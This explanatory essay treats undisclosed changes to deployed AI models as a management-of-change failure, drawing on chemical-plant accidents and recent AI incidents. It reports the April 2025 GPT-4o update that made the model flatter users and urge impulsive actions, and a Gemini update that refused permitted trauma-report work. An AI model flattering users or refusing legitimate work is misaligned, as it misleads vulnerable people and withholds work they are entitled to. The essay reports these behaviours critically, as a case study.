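# Silent AI model updates as a management-of-change failure

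## Management of change in chemical plants, and what counts as a silent model update

Management of change (MOC) is a written procedure by which a plant reviews, authorises, communicates and records a modification before it takes effect. The chemical industry and its regulators developed it because modifications to plants that had been running well kept killing people. AI providers, the companies that run models and serve them to others, have a related problem. A provider can alter a model while millions of people and programs are using it, and those users may never hear of it. A silent update is an alteration that materially affects the model's behaviour and that the provider does not disclose. The process-safety rules for chemical plants do not apply to AI, so the comparison is only of method.

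### Flixborough

Management of change owes much to an explosion on 1 June 1974 at Flixborough in Lincolnshire, where Nypro (UK) made an ingredient of nylon. The plant passed cyclohexane, which behaves much like petrol, through a chain of six reactors at 155°C and a pressure of 8.8 kg/cm². On 27 March staff found reactor 5 leaking, and the next morning the plant manager saw a crack in it about six feet long. At a meeting that day, staff decided to remove the reactor, connect reactors 4 and 6 with a pipe, and restart the plant. The Court of Inquiry's report, *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), found that nobody at the meeting thought the connection was "anything other than a routine plumbing job".

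The two reactors stood at different heights, so the bypass pipe needed a dog-leg. The openings were 28 inches wide, but the largest suitable pipe on site was 20. Engineers checked that a straight pipe of that width would carry the flow and hold the pressure, but nobody calculated the forces on a bent one fitted between two flexible bellows, where the thrust at working pressure was about 38 tonnes. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. Nobody consulted the bellows manufacturer's guide, which warned against this arrangement. The works engineer had left early in the year, and no qualified mechanical engineer remained on site to object. Staff tested the assembly for leaks, at 9 kg/cm², but not for strength. The Court thought that a test to the British Standard, at a pressure above the 11 kg/cm² setting of the safety valves, would almost certainly have broken the bypass and averted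 the disaster.

The plant restarted on 1 April, and the bypass worked without trouble for two months. After a shutdown for an unrelated leak, the restart on 1 June exposed it to higher pressure and temperature than before, though still within what careful operators might allow. The bypass burst, the escaping vapour exploded, and 28 people died, 18 of them in the control room. The Court found that the plant had been well designed and blamed "a modification which destroyed its integrity". It recommended that companies design, build, test and maintain modifications to the same standards as the original plant.

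The reason the pipe failed on that particular day is less settled. Turney's *Flixborough 50 Years On* describes a later theory from the industrial chemist Ralph King that water met the hot cyclohexane, flashed into vapour and raised the pressure. In experiments for the UK's Health and Safety Executive in 2000, this raised the pressure by almost 4 bar. King thought a well-built plant would probably have survived such a rise. On either account, two months of uneventful operation were weak evidence that the change was safe, because the plant had not yet met the conditions under which the pipe would fail.

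The crack in reactor 5 also resulted from an unexamined change. Staff had sprayed cooling water on the reactor to dilute a small leak, and an additive had made the water rich in nitrate, which corroded the steel until it cracked. Mundy, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, argues from this that recognising a change is half the task, since people tend to think MOC is for engineering projects, and using a water hose does not look like one. He also doubts that a formal review would have caught the danger unless it had included both a chemist and a corrosion specialist.

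The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Flixborough Case History* (2005) faults Nypro for having no adequate system for controlling changes, but notes that the present understanding of management of change did not generally exist in 1974. Turney's earlier conference paper, *Flixborough*, points to the first issue of the *Loss Prevention Bulletin*, which appeared within months of the explosion and called for thorough hazard studies of even minor modifications.

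### What the US rule requires

In the United States MOC is a legal duty. OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a rule of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration that dates from 1992 and carries the number 29 CFR 1910.119, sets it out in paragraph (l). The rule covers processes that involve listed chemicals above set quantities, or 10,000 pounds or more of flammable gas or liquid, with some exceptions. Employers at such sites must write and follow procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures, and to any facility that affects the process. Those procedures must deal with five matters before any change goes ahead:

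- The technical basis for the change, which is to say why anyone expects it to work. At Flixborough this would have meant calculations for the pipe as built, bend included.
- The impact on safety and health. This is where a hazard review belongs, a structured search for the ways the change could cause harm. Paragraph (l) names no method for it.
- Modifications to operating procedures. New equipment may need different limits, or a different start-up sequence.
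- The time period necessary for the change.
- Authorisation requirements, so that somebody with the standing to refuse has to agree.

The employer must then inform and train everyone whose work the change affects, including maintenance staff and contractors, before the process or the affected part of it starts up. If the change makes the plant's safety information or operating procedures out of date, the employer must update them. Larger modifications also need a pre-startup safety review. Before any hazardous chemical enters the process, this review must confirm that the construction matches the design and that operators have finished their training.

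Two features of this list matter for the comparison with AI. First, the plant must think the change through and give notice before making it. Second, paragraph (l) requires notice to the people who work on the process, but not to the plant's customers.

How much review a change needs is partly a matter of judgement. OSHA's non-binding guidance suggests that a checklist and one authorised reviewer may be enough for a minor, well-understood change, while a complex one may need a full hazard evaluation and approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments.

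### Replacement in kind

Paragraph (l) does not cover replacements in kind. A replacement in kind is "a replacement which satisfies the design specification", so swapping a worn valve for one of the same material, size and pressure rating needs no review.

The exemption works only because another part of the rule requires the employer to keep a specification. The written safety information must include the materials of construction, the piping diagrams, the design basis of the relief system, and safe upper and lower limits for such things as temperature, pressure, flow and composition. Without those documents, nobody can show that the new valve meets the specification. OSHA's guidance treats day-to-day operation in the same way. Operators may use their own judgment within the written limits, but any operation outside them needs review and approval. The guidance's examples of changes include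 a change in catalyst and a revision to a computer program.

### Two accidents in 1998

An accident at the CONDEA Vista detergent-chemicals plant in Baltimore began with a change in catalyst, according to *Management of Change*, a 2001 safety bulletin from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. For years the plant had fed its catalyst, powdered aluminium chloride, straight into the reactor. About three months before the accident, it switched to feeding in powdered aluminium, which reacted with hydrogen chloride inside the reactor to form the same catalyst. But aluminium is denser than aluminium chloride, and staff at first added too much of it. The agitator could not keep it moving, so it settled as sludge and plugged the outlet at the bottom.

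Neither high-pressure nitrogen nor hours of flushing with oil cleared the plug. A plant chemist found that water did not react with fresh aluminium but did react with the sludge, giving off heat and a white gas. He still concluded that water would work as a solvent. He and an engineer recommended adding a large surplus of it as fast as possible, so that the water would absorb the heat. They watched the temperature reading rise by 5 to 10°C and level off, and went home, but the sensor was in a stagnant length of pipe and did not show the temperature of the process.

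That evening two supervisors agreed by telephone to try a short burst of steam. The one-line instruction that reached the night shift did not say "short". On 13 October 1998, an operator began injecting steam continuously, and minutes later the reactor exploded. The explosion injured four people and caused about $13 million in damage.

The plant made two changes, the new catalyst process and the improvised fix for its side effect, and a hazard review of either might have interrupted the chain of events. The bulletin states this more firmly for the fix, since an approval step would have put the plan in front of a technical manager, who may have seen what was wrong with it. Preventing this kind of failure is one of the main purposes of MOC, which the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) describes as making sure that a change that corrects one problem does not introduce another.

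Six weeks later, at the Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington, workers judged a partly filled coke drum safe to open because sensors on its outer surface read about 230°F, compared with 800°F for a typical full drum. The core of the material inside was still hot, and when they opened the bottom of the drum, the escaping vapour caught fire and killed six people.

### Temporary changes, emergencies and the temptation to skip the procedure

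The U.S. Chemical Safety Board notes that both 1998 crews had time to investigate more thoroughly. It wants management of change to cover departures from normal operation as well as new equipment.

The MOC procedure also covers temporary changes. OSHA warns that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes, and that without a time limit they tend to become permanent. The employer should set and monitor a time limit, and use the MOC procedure to check that equipment and procedures return to their original condition when the change ends. Mundy recommends that managers track the number of temporary changes past their due date.

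Real emergencies need a faster procedure. Mundy reports that some companies let staff make the change under a shortened one and assess it more fully at the first opportunity. The shortened procedure must keep the core of the normal one, and it is safe only if someone competent to refuse a change is on duty at all hours. That is hard for a plant that runs through nights and weekends without full engineering cover.

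Practitioners say that management of change often breaks down. In *Common Failures in Management of Change*, Clarke draws on nearly 25 years as an insurance risk engineer and doubts that he sees any element of process safety abused more often, except possibly work permits. This is his impression, not a count, but others describe how such failures happen. Mundy writes that an inefficient procedure can delay safety improvements or lead people to bypass it. Olsen, in *Temporary Management of Change*, adds that companies' fear of temporary changes may push them into worse practices. If every alteration has to be reviewed like a new plant, staff will stop reporting alterations, and fewer will be reviewed. The same problem applies to software, where changes are far more frequent.

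### What a silent update is

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change to a deployed AI system that materially alters how it behaves towards users and that the provider has not made public. To score companies, the paper uses a more precise test, under which a change is silent unless a disclosure ties it to a named version and an effective date. A blog post promising "general improvements" would not meet that requirement. Neither definition requires harm, and a silent update may well leave users better off. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because of the model's behaviour, not because of a lack of notice.

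The definition says "system" rather than "model" for a reason that a single request makes plain. Suppose a customer asks a pharmacy's chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. The pharmacy is a deployer, an organisation that builds a product on a provider's model. Its software sends her question through the provider's API, the interface for such requests, together with a system prompt, the standing instructions that tell the model how to behave. From there several components can shape the answer:

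- A router may choose which of several models replies, perhaps a cheaper one if the question looks simple.
- A safety classifier, a separate program that screens text for harmful content, may let the question through or stop it.
- A retrieval component may look up documents and put passages from them in front of the model.
- The model computes its reply from its weights, the numbers it acquired in training. The provider may have retrained them since last week.
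- The weights run at some numerical precision. Rounding them more coarsely, which engineers call quantization, saves memory and money and can alter the output.

The provider may also add or revise standing instructions of its own. Any of these can change overnight while the pharmacy's software keeps sending the same request to the same model name. The customer might get a vaguer answer, a refusal, or an answer that no longer advises speaking to a pharmacist, and the pharmacy would have no obvious way to tell which part had changed.

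Abraham and Bucknall sort such changes into layers. The model layer includes new weights and quantization. The system layer includes system prompts, classifiers, retrieval, routing, the tools available to a model, and the amount of computation allowed per reply. A surface layer covers differences between a provider's chatbot and its API, and switches from one model to another mid-conversation. An undisclosed change to a safety classifier counts as a silent update even if the weights don't change. Abraham and Bucknall observe that many changes happen in the system layer, while current governance frameworks focus mainly on the model.

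A provider that rounds its weights more coarsely could regard the result as the same model at lower cost, much as a fitter regards a new valve. Checking that claim would require a design specification, the counterpart of the plant's written limits, that sets out how the model must behave and how far it may stray. Models lack such a specification, and the word "materially" in the definition depends on it too. Abraham and Bucknall similarly complain that regulators' frameworks use the terms "material" or "substantial" change without clearly defining when a change qualifies.

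### Aliases, snapshots and pinning

Deployers can keep a model from changing by requesting a snapshot, which is one fixed version of the model with its own identifier, such as OpenAI's gpt-5-2025-08-07. An alias is a name that the provider can point at different snapshots over time. According to the providers' documentation, Anthropic's aliases "update over time", and Google's auto-updated alias for a Gemini model always points to the latest stable version. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat in continuous use from May 2024 while the model behind it went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Deployers cannot always tell a snapshot from an alias by its name, because Anthropic has used undated identifiers for fixed snapshots since its Claude 4.6 generation.

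Moving an alias is not a silent update if the provider discloses the change. DeepSeek recorded its releases in a public changelog, so anyone who read it could learn that the model had changed. Management of change requires more than disclosure. A chemical plant must notify and train its operators before start-up, so it would fail its duty if it told them only through a changelog, where an entry may appear on the day of the switch or after it.

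Pinning means requesting a named snapshot instead of an alias, so that the model should stay the same until the deployer decides to switch snapshots. The pharmacy could then schedule each upgrade and test it beforehand. Setting the model's temperature to zero makes it favour its most likely wording, which reduces variation between replies from a given snapshot but doesn't prevent that snapshot from being replaced.

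Pinning also doesn't cover everything on the list above. The identifier returned with each reply is the provider's own assertion. Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard, which grades what providers disclose, found no public way at any of the nine providers it examined to check that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind the identifier match the system the provider evaluated. A deployer who pins a snapshot fixes the model's name and, if the provider keeps its word, its weights, but the provider can still change the classifier in front of the model at any time.

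## Incident reports: the GPT-4o update of April 2025 and other cases

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and reversed the update within days. The case is unusually well documented, mainly because the company published a long account of its mistakes. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users and flatter them. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI accepted that this could be a safety issue because many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

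The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they saw that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April they began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new problems.

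### The cause OpenAI proposed

OpenAI trains an update partly by having the model write responses, scoring them with several reward signals, and adjusting the model towards those that score well. The signals include whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the updated model behaves.

The April update combined several candidate improvements, including changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. That signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

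An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 4 points above a flattering one, and each of three new signals scores the flattering reply 1.5 points higher. The candid reply still scores higher overall by 2.5 points with one new signal and by 1 point with two, but with all three the flattering reply scores half a point higher. Testing the new signals one at a time would not have revealed the problem.

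Some of OpenAI's changes were not reward signals, and the company was less sure about some of the changes than others. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI's account also doesn't report an experiment that removed the changes one by one, so its explanation is a plausible hypothesis, written a week after the event by people who knew the system well.

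### Why the tests passed

OpenAI tested the combined model with offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on areas such as mathematics, coding and chat performance. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on deployment tracked sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and a flattering model passes those easily.

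OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new model and comparing their results with those for the old one. These users seemed to like the new model. But the measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which the update had also used as a training reward. A model trained to earn approval should do well in a test that measures approval, so the result was much weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI makes the milder claim that the tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

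Expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch to get a feel for it, came closest to catching the problem. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh good metrics against the testers' vague concerns. It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

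Willison (2025), a software developer commenting on OpenAI's account, thinks the company's biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. He is probably right, but this is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI does not report how often testers had raised similar concerns about earlier updates that turned out fine. If they raise them about most updates, letting testers stop a launch would stop most launches.

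### The update against the MOC duties

OpenAI reviewed the update in several ways and then deliberately decided to release it, which is far more than happened at the Flixborough meeting. The management-of-change duties that apply to plants help show more exactly where OpenAI's process failed.

The update had a technical basis, since OpenAI had reasons to expect each change to help. OpenAI evaluated the changes both individually and together, but it describes no analysis of how they might interact, and it attributes the damage to their interaction.

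Hazard identification failed more plainly. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers at the company were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research had not yet become part of the deployment process. The company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. It is the nearest thing in this case to a plant's design specification, but a specification is of little use during a change if nobody checks the new part against it, and OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy.

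The duties on operating procedures and time limits fit less well. The closest counterpart to an operating procedure is the system prompt, which OpenAI mentions only as a remedy. OpenAI meant the update to be permanent, so no time limit applied. The Sunday-night patch was an emergency change to a live product, and some plants keep a shortened procedure for such changes. OpenAI does not say who reviewed the patch or how, and the rollback followed so quickly that any side effects had little time to show.

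OpenAI had an authorisation process for launches, but its criteria were poor. Some safety results could already block a launch, but OpenAI used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress, and testers' misgivings had no fixed weight. The people deciding could refuse the launch and had a reason to, but under the process they had no basis for putting that reason ahead of favourable metrics. OpenAI has since promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

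OpenAI also admits that it failed to give proper notice. It expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it did not announce it proactively, and its release notes did not include enough information about what had changed. In effect, the company treated the update almost as a replacement in kind because it guessed that the change would be small.

This last criticism has two limits. The plant rule requires notice to workers, not customers, and ordinary ChatGPT users are more like customers, so the argument for telling them needs another basis, perhaps that they were directly exposed to the hazard and could have looked out for it. The account also concerns GPT-4o in ChatGPT and documents no change to the API, so it is poor evidence about what happens to a deployer who has pinned a snapshot.

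### Three other companies

Google, xAI and Anthropic have also had incidents. Google's case concerns its Gemini family of models. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok, a chatbot that answers posts on the social network X. Anthropic makes the Claude models and Claude Code, a tool for programmers.

| Case | What changed | Notice | How people found it | Duration | Duty that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
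| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May 2025 | A dated model name began to return a newer model | Blog post and changelog, on the day | Developers saw worse output and a new version label | Permanent on the Gemini API | Notice in advance |
| Grok, May 2025 | A political instruction entered the system prompt | Public statement the next day | Users saw off-topic replies | A few hours | Authorisation |
| Claude, August–September 2025 | Three infrastructure bugs degraded replies | Incident reports, after complaints | Users complained | About a month | Hard to assign, since nobody planned a change in behaviour |
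| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Reasoning effort, handling of past reasoning, system prompt | Message in the product for the first; none mentioned for the others | Users complained | 34, 15 and 4 days | Hazard review |

#### Google's redirected model name

The Gemini case is the most directly relevant to pinning. In April 2025 Google released a paid preview called gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25, and the date in the name suggested a snapshot. On 6 May Kilpatrick (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, announced a newer version, 05-06, and mentioned near the end that the older name "now points to the most recent version". He wrote that developers did not need to take any action. Google's changelog recorded the change the same day and lists no earlier warning.

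Google named the versions and the date of the redirection, so it was not silent by the stricter test that Abraham and Bucknall use for scoring. Developers still called it silent, and the notice was easy to miss. Willison had already rushed out a release of his own software to support the new name when he reached the end of Google's post and found that the release was unnecessary. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a long thread on Google's developer forum, one paying user described spending hours looking for a fault in his code. He had requested 03-25, but the replies were labelled 05-06.

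Another participant in the same thread tested the models directly instead of relying on labels. He fixed the random seed, set the temperature to zero and compared the text, the token counts and the probabilities the model gave to its words. With these settings, two names for the same model should produce nearly identical results. On Vertex AI, a separate Google service, the two dated names produced completely different results. Google was evidently still running the March model there, and developers who read the thread could move to it.

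The most serious reported harm involved software that turns written accounts by survivors of rape and other trauma into structured reports for the police, lawyers or therapists. The developer's forum post, *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, complained that the new model refused this material even with every safety filter off. Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support*, which draws on an interview in The Register with the Australian developer Jack Darcy, adds that users got stuck during intake interviews with clients. Google confirmed it knew of the report but did not explain the change.

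All of this comes from developers with a grievance, and nobody has counted the people affected. Neither account makes clear which model name the software was requesting when it failed. If Darcy had moved to 05-06 himself, the redirection did not cause the failure, though it did prevent him from moving back to the old preview on the same API. Someone on the forum also objected that a preview is for testing, not production. The objection is fair, since a service for people in distress needs its own hazard review before it depends on a preview, but it does not explain why Google kept the old date on a different model.

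Google handled the next change differently, announcing to developers in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 05-06 deprecation notice* (2025) that it would retire 05-06 on 19 June. Developers objected, one because repeating the baseline tests would cost thousands of dollars, and Google postponed the date. On 26 June it redirected both older names to the stable version. Advance notice let the people affected object before the decision was final, which is also much of its value in an industrial plant.

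#### Grok's unauthorised instruction

OpenAI reviewed its update and reached the wrong conclusion, whereas at xAI someone bypassed the review. According to the company's statement, reproduced in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025 directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. For a few hours the bot brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts, including a question about a baseball player's statistics. NBC DFW's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it 'appears that I was instructed'* (2025) reports that CNBC reporters got similar answers from several accounts. By the next morning the answers had changed.

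xAI had a review process for prompt changes, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes its admission that the change circumvented it. Something similar had happened in February. Fortune (2025) reported then that an employee had altered the prompt without asking anyone for confirmation, telling Grok to ignore sources which accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users spotted that instruction because they could read the prompt. A procedure that one employee can bypass twice in three months depends entirely on good manners.

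After the May incident, xAI promised further checks, round-the-clock monitoring and publication of Grok's prompts, according to IT-Online. Publishing prompts only helps if the record is complete. When Grok produced antisemitic posts in July, xAI blamed a passage in the system prompt, but Willison could not find that passage in the company's published prompt history.

#### Anthropic's two postmortems

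Anthropic's first case fits the comparison less well, because nobody intended to change how Claude behaved. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes three faults. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some replies contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have. According to the dates quoted in *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025), one bug affected a small percentage of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model from 5 August to 4 September, and more of them in the last week. Some users suspected that Anthropic was saving money at their expense. Anthropic denied this, and wrote in the postmortem passage Willison reproduces that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load.

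Users can't tell a bug of this kind from an update, but the difference matters a great deal for management of change. A procedure that starts when somebody proposes a modification can't catch an effect that nobody proposed. It could have helped only if a change to the servers had caused the fault and staff had recognised that the change might alter the model's answers.

The second case involved deliberate changes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* details the company's findings, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) summarises them. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before answering, because long waits made the tool appear frozen. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays. Anthropic explained the reason in the product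 and later added reminders that users could choose a higher setting, but most stayed on the default. It reversed the change on 7 April after complaints. This was the most orderly of the three changes, with a technical basis and notice to users, but the shorter delays still turned out not to be worth the loss of intelligence.

On 26 March Anthropic shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less of the reasoning behind its earlier choices. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and internal use by Anthropic staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause.

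The last change, on 16 April, most closely resembles the GPT-4o update. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final reply. Several weeks of testing had found no behaviour that got worse. Staff ran a broader set of evaluations only after the complaints, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and they withdrew the line on 20 April. Here too, the harm came from the line's combination with other changes to the prompt, and the tests before launch were too narrow to reveal it. None of the three changes affected the API, so deployers who called the models directly would have seen no difference.

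### What these cases cannot show

The companies wrote most of this evidence themselves. A Court of Inquiry investigated Flixborough, but OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each investigated their own conduct and chose what to publish. Their accounts contain admissions that a company is unlikely to invent, but outsiders can't check the causes they propose. Candour also distorts comparisons between companies, and Anthropic has two rows in the table partly because it published two explanations.

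The cases also came to light mostly through complaints, which are a crude way to detect faults. Anthropic at first found it hard to distinguish the 2026 reports from ordinary variation in user feedback. The first of the three changes had already taken effect and ended by 14 April, when *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) described the discontent. Users are also least likely to complain about a fault they like. The people who tried the new GPT-4o in the A/B test liked it, so a slightly milder version might have stayed in place for months without anyone objecting.

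The cases also don't give a failure rate. OpenAI mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, and it rolled one back. But a rate of one in five would be meaningless, because the five exclude smaller changes and the updates nobody complained about may also have done harm.

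## Measurements: how served models change and what providers disclose

Complaints reveal only the changes that users notice and dislike, so researchers have also tried to measure changes directly. The best-known early attempt, Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The researchers asked both snapshots of each model the same questions through OpenAI's API at a low temperature.

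### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The most widely quoted result came from a test that asked models whether a number was prime, with an instruction to reason step by step. On 500 primes and 500 composite numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about the same as guessing. The June snapshot did not follow the instruction. Its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4, and it called nearly every number composite. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

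Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 50 easy programming problems. The share of its answers that ran and passed the tests as delivered fell from 52% for the March snapshot to 10% for the June one. The prompt had asked for code only, but the June snapshot wrapped its code in formatting marks, which stopped it from running. With the extra text removed, the June snapshot scored 70% and the March one still scored 52%.

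Narayanan and Kapoor's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* argued that the study showed a change in GPT-4's behaviour, not the loss of capability that many readers took it to prove. A model acquires its capabilities in a long, expensive first stage of training, which providers do not repeat. They then regularly adjust its behaviour through cheaper fine-tuning, which can bring out or suppress a capability. The first version of the study had also tested only primes, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 composites and concluded that neither snapshot was really checking for factors, since the March snapshot almost always guessed prime and the June snapshot almost always guessed composite.

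Chen and colleagues later added the composites that produced the figures above, but these do not settle the argument. They drew the composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where roughly four in five are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March snapshot could therefore have earned much of its score on composites by identifying numbers that were even or ended in 5. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out every number with a prime factor below 30.

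The programming result supports the reply more clearly, since the June snapshot wrote better code but in a form that broke other software. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this is little comfort to a developer whose product has stopped working. Behaviour matters most for change control, because a deployer whose alias moved from one snapshot to the other would have had to repair its software, however capable the new model was.

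The update also had good effects. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. When the researchers added a popular jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals, the figure fell from 78% to 31%. Zou says in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very difficult to say in general whether either model is improving. OpenAI had labelled both snapshots, so the study compared two known versions rather than catching a provider changing a model behind a fixed name.

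### Negative flips

An update can improve a model on average and still break things that used to work. Suppose a deployer tests both versions on 1,000 cases, and the old one gets 850 right and the new one 880.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 810 | 40 | 850 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 80 | 150 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises by 3 percentage points, but 110 cases, or 11%, change outcome. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) calls the 40 that go from right to wrong "negative flips", a term from earlier work on model updates. If most of the 40 concern drug interactions, the pharmacy with the chatbot would be better off refusing the upgrade. Management of change exists largely to prevent changes that improve overall performance but introduce serious new errors.

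GPT-4's accuracy on questions from the US medical licensing exam fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, while 12.2% of its answers changed. The fall alone means that at least 4.2% of the questions were negative flips, where a right answer became wrong. If every changed answer moved between right and wrong, 8.2% of the questions went from right to wrong and 4.0% from wrong to right, so the share of negative flips lies between 4.2% and 8.2%.

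Some of those flips may be noise. Chen and colleagues ran an opinion survey twice on each of two GPT-3.5 snapshots. Between runs, 2.8% of the answers differed for the March snapshot and 7.0% for the June snapshot. Between the two snapshots, 27% differed, so most of that change was real. Anyone counting flips needs to run the old version twice first to get this kind of baseline.

Chishti and colleagues tested several Claude models on 25 programming prompts, with three to five runs per prompt. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. They think this suggests a silent infrastructure change, but with so few runs, ordinary variation could explain it equally well. More usefully, they found that database and authentication tasks stayed stable across versions while tasks requiring structured data drifted, a difference that a single overall score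 would have obscured.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for judging deployed AI systems, offer a simple measure of drift between consecutive versions:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here x is a request drawn from those the system normally receives, and gₜ(x) is the type of outcome version t produces, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. D is the probability that the two versions produce different types of outcome. If the only types are "right" and "wrong", D in the example above is 0.11.

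D does not separate the 70 gains from the 40 losses, so Abbas and colleagues treat a value above zero as a reason to inspect the affected requests, not as a failure in itself. D also does not reflect changes in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same. If the pharmacy's chatbot answers the ibuprofen question before and after an update, D shows no change, even if the new answer leaves out the advice to speak to a pharmacist. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend scoring correctness separately.

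Rare faults are even harder to find. Suppose an update causes a harmful reply in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, and testers run 300 trial conversations. The chance that all 300 look normal is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. Testers would need about 3,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing the fault, while a service with a million conversations a day would produce about 1,000 harmful replies in that time. The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use and that testers would recognise the fault. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, so more trials would not have helped it catch the problem in GPT-4o.

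### Detecting a change from outside

Outsiders can't inspect the weights behind an API, so they have to infer changes from the model's output. Researchers compare many replies statistically, because comparing two replies word for word does not work. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 queries to commercial services and to their own copies of the same models, with random sampling switched off, and the outputs never matched exactly. Differences in hardware and software are enough to alter the text.

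*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced an early method of this kind. The tester collects one set of replies from the API today and another from a reference, which may be a trusted copy of the model or the same API at an earlier date. For each pair of replies to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which the two texts match. If the same model wrote both sets, replies from different sets should resemble each other about as much as replies within a set. The test statistic is the average similarity within the first set, plus that within the second, minus twice the average similarity between them. To check whether the statistic is larger than chance would produce, the tester can shuffle the replies between the sets many times and recalculate it.

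In simulations with about ten replies to each of 25 prompts, Gao and colleagues' test detected quantized or watermarked models with a median success rate of 77.4%. They then applied it to four of Meta's open-weight Llama models, which other companies can serve because Meta publishes the weights. They collected samples in summer 2024 from 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one company), at less than $1 per audit. Replies from 11 endpoints differed significantly from those of Meta's published weights. Some endpoints' replies differed more from this reference than a different model's would have. At the time of writing, only two of the nine companies serving these models disclosed optimisations that would alter the output.

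A statistical difference does not mean worse answers, and the size of the difference was only moderately related to the gap in accuracy on a programming test. Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and says Together did not see the results before publication.

Cai and colleagues examined how well such tests work against a provider trying to save money undetected. Trained classifiers could not distinguish the text of quantized models from that of the originals, scoring close to 50%. Quantization barely changed benchmark scores for most models. The test from Gao and colleagues could detect quantization in larger models, but it did no better than chance when the provider sent only a fifth of requests to the quantized version. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send those to the genuine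 model.

Cai and colleagues found log probabilities more informative. These show the probability the model assigned to each possible next token (a word or part of one), but the provider has to supply them and can stop doing so. The strongest check they discuss uses a secure area of the processor that can attest to the code and weights it is running. In their trial, this reduced throughput by less than 3% under heavy load, so the main obstacle is persuading providers to offer it.

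#### Continuous monitoring

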